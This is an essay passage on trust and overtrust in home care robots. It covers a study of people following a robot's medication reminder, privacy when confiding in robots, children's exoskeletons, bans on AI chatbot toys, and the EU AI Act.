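Adults at home may have to choose between what a robot tells them and what they remember. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video filmed from the viewpoint of someone who lives with a healthcare robot. The robot says it is 4 p.m. and time to take a medicine, but the person remembers that the medicine is due at 5 p.m. Participants said what they would do in that person's place.

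In all, 113 people chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time, so 68% of those who chose one of the two times chose the robot's. Nine others gave a different answer, and one would not have taken the medicine.

The researchers had made four versions of the video, varying the robot's friendliness and transparency. In the two friendly versions, the robot greeted the person and recalled earlier conversations, but this made no significant difference to people's choices. In the low-transparency versions, the robot only repeated the time. In the high-transparency versions, it checked its records and explained that someone had changed the schedule on an iPad through the family's shared account.

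| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot's time | 73% | 63% |
| Thought the person had probably made a mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Thought someone else had probably changed the schedule | 5% | 35% |

The first row leaves out the ten people who chose neither time. The ten-point difference in that row was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from a few points in the other direction to about 25 points. The explanation clearly changed what people thought had gone wrong. That change should have affected how many people followed the robot, because 87% of those who blamed the person's mistake followed it, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought someone else had changed the schedule. A larger study might therefore find that transparency reduces reliance on the robot.

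Wang and colleagues interpret the overall result as a tendency towards overtrust. They don't say which time was correct, however, and it can be reasonable to believe a written record over someone's memory. Suppose a person remembers the right time 80% of the time and the robot's schedule is right 95% of the time. If they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the robot is

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 83%.

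If anybody in the house can edit the schedule and it is right only 60% of the time, the chance falls to 27%. People should therefore be much more cautious when they learn of an unexplained change. The study's strongest evidence of overtrust comes from the 12 people who thought someone else had altered the schedule and still followed it, although some may have assumed the change was correct.

The participants were also choosing between a robot and a stranger's memory. Their average age was 41, none of them had to take any medicine, and the questionnaire didn't let them choose to check the label or phone a pharmacist. Older people who take several medicines might defer to the robot more, because they doubt their memory, or less, because they know their own routine.

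The experiment is most useful for showing how many people can influence a home robot. A partner might change the wrong person's reminder by accident, or a child might do it while playing. Wang and colleagues also mention that a domestic abuser could alter a robot's settings to control or harm a victim. A victim who trusts the robot because it has always been right would then be unknowingly trusting the abuser. The researchers call for better control over who can change what. For medicines, the robot could require a pharmacist or a named carer to confirm any change, which would protect even a user who never questions the robot.

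### Confiding in a robot

Kok and Soh raise a related concern about privacy. A child or patient who grows fond of a robot may confide in it, and if the robot can record, someone else may be able to misuse what they say. In earlier research, adults revealed sensitive information to a robot during a treasure hunt. A lonely person who talks to the same robot every evening could reveal far more, even if nobody is trying to draw it out of them.

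People can also give information away without speaking. Kok and Soh point out that a robot's data may include medical information, such as a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. They suggest differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to data so that others can learn little about any individual. This can limit what a company's data analysis reveals about someone, but it doesn't stop a relative from playing back the robot's recordings.

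Kok and Soh also give an example of confiding that helps people. In health screenings, patients told a virtual human, an animated interviewer on a screen, medical facts they would have kept from a doctor for fear of being judged. A patient who admits to heavy drinking or suicidal thoughts can get treatment. A rule that discouraged everyone from confiding in machines would prevent this benefit.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, by Gale Lucas and colleagues in 2014, participants who believed that a computer alone was interviewing them were less afraid to disclose personal information than those who believed a person was operating it. This suggests that people were so open because they felt safer when they thought nobody was watching. If a clinician will read the transcript, patients need to know beforehand, even though some will then say less. Otherwise the interviewer gets them to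 open up by misleading them about who is listening, and the arrangement would fail Baier's test.

The same openness can help or harm a patient, depending on who receives the information and whether the patient agreed to it. A hospital that explains its screening and has a duty of confidentiality is very different from a toy company that stores a child's conversations. Parents can agree for a young child, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the child may want to tell a toy something she doesn't want her parents to hear.

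### Protection and the harm of withholding help

Restricting robots to protect vulnerable people risks paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good. The usual defence is that the person doesn't understand what they are choosing. That defence applies to people who overtrust a robot, because they have a false belief about it, but not to an older woman who knows her robot's error rate and would still rather live at home with it than move into a care home.

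Withholding a robot's help can also do more harm than overtrust. If the patient described earlier, who acts on 18 wrong reminders a year, would make 60 equally serious medication mistakes without the robot, taking it away to prevent overtrust would lead to 42 more mistakes a year. Having a pharmacist check the schedule would remove some of the robot's errors and keep most of its benefit.

An exoskeleton may benefit a child who can't walk unaided in ways that a safety assessment leaves out. When Borenstein and colleagues asked where children might want to wear one, 77 of the 97 parents chose school, and one added "Any time he is among peers". Using the exoskeleton only in the clinic is safer, but it doesn't let the child wear it at school or among peers. Parents, therapists and children could agree on particular places and activities, such as level corridors with an adult nearby, and add more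 as the child gains experience.

The case for restriction is stronger for AI toys, because children lose less if they can't have one. The National (2025) reports that even PIRG sees possible benefits in personalised help with learning, but a child can get such help from a teacher, a parent or a program that isn't presented as a friend.

American states have begun to ban toys that let children talk to AI chatbots. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on making and distributing them in New York, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York* (Giella, 2026) reports that the ban will not take effect in time for the 2026 holiday season. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that a California law will soon ban sales for four years and that Amazon has removed most of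 these toys from its listings.

A temporary ban seems defensible when the users are too young to judge the product and even careful parents may miss its faults. The bans treat the best toys like the worst, though, and only two of the seven toys in PIRG's 2026 tests gave explicit or dangerous answers. Lawmakers could use the time to decide what a toy must do to be allowed back, for instance pass a safety test that lasts as long as a child's typical conversation.

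### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to what they do and how risky they are, whether or not they have a body. It covers a robot whose software uses its inputs to work out what to say or do, but probably not one that only plays back a script, as Vollmer's did.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour, intentionally or not, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion robot that used an 85-year-old's confusion to sell her things she couldn't afford would be a fairly clear case. A toy that tells a child where to find knives is a less clear case, because it fails to protect the child but may not be exploiting a vulnerability.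 The article does not ban a robot merely because people overtrust it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. A robot's AI can count as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to assess before sale. This includes many medical devices, and so probably many AI-controlled exoskeletons. It includes only some toys, because toymakers who follow the official standards can usually assess their own products. A robot can also count as high-risk if it has a use on the Act's list, which includes recognising emotions and grading students. A home robot that only reminds people to take their pills could fall outside both categories if it doesn't count as a medical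 device.

As of December 2026, only some of these rules apply. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has applied since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Such a notice may help an adult on the phone, but a three-year-old playing with a talking panda will understand little of it.

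The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk products, including Article 14, do not yet apply to medical robots or toys. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the Commission proposed moving the date from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

Even when Article 14 applies, it will protect patients more in clinics than at home. A clinic can assign a trained therapist to supervise an exoskeleton and watch for her own tendency to over-rely on it. At home the only supervisor may be the patient or a relative, and the Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A relative who secretly changed a medication schedule might be committing a crime under other laws, but a company could meet all its obligations under the Act and still leave the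 patient dependent on that relative's honesty.
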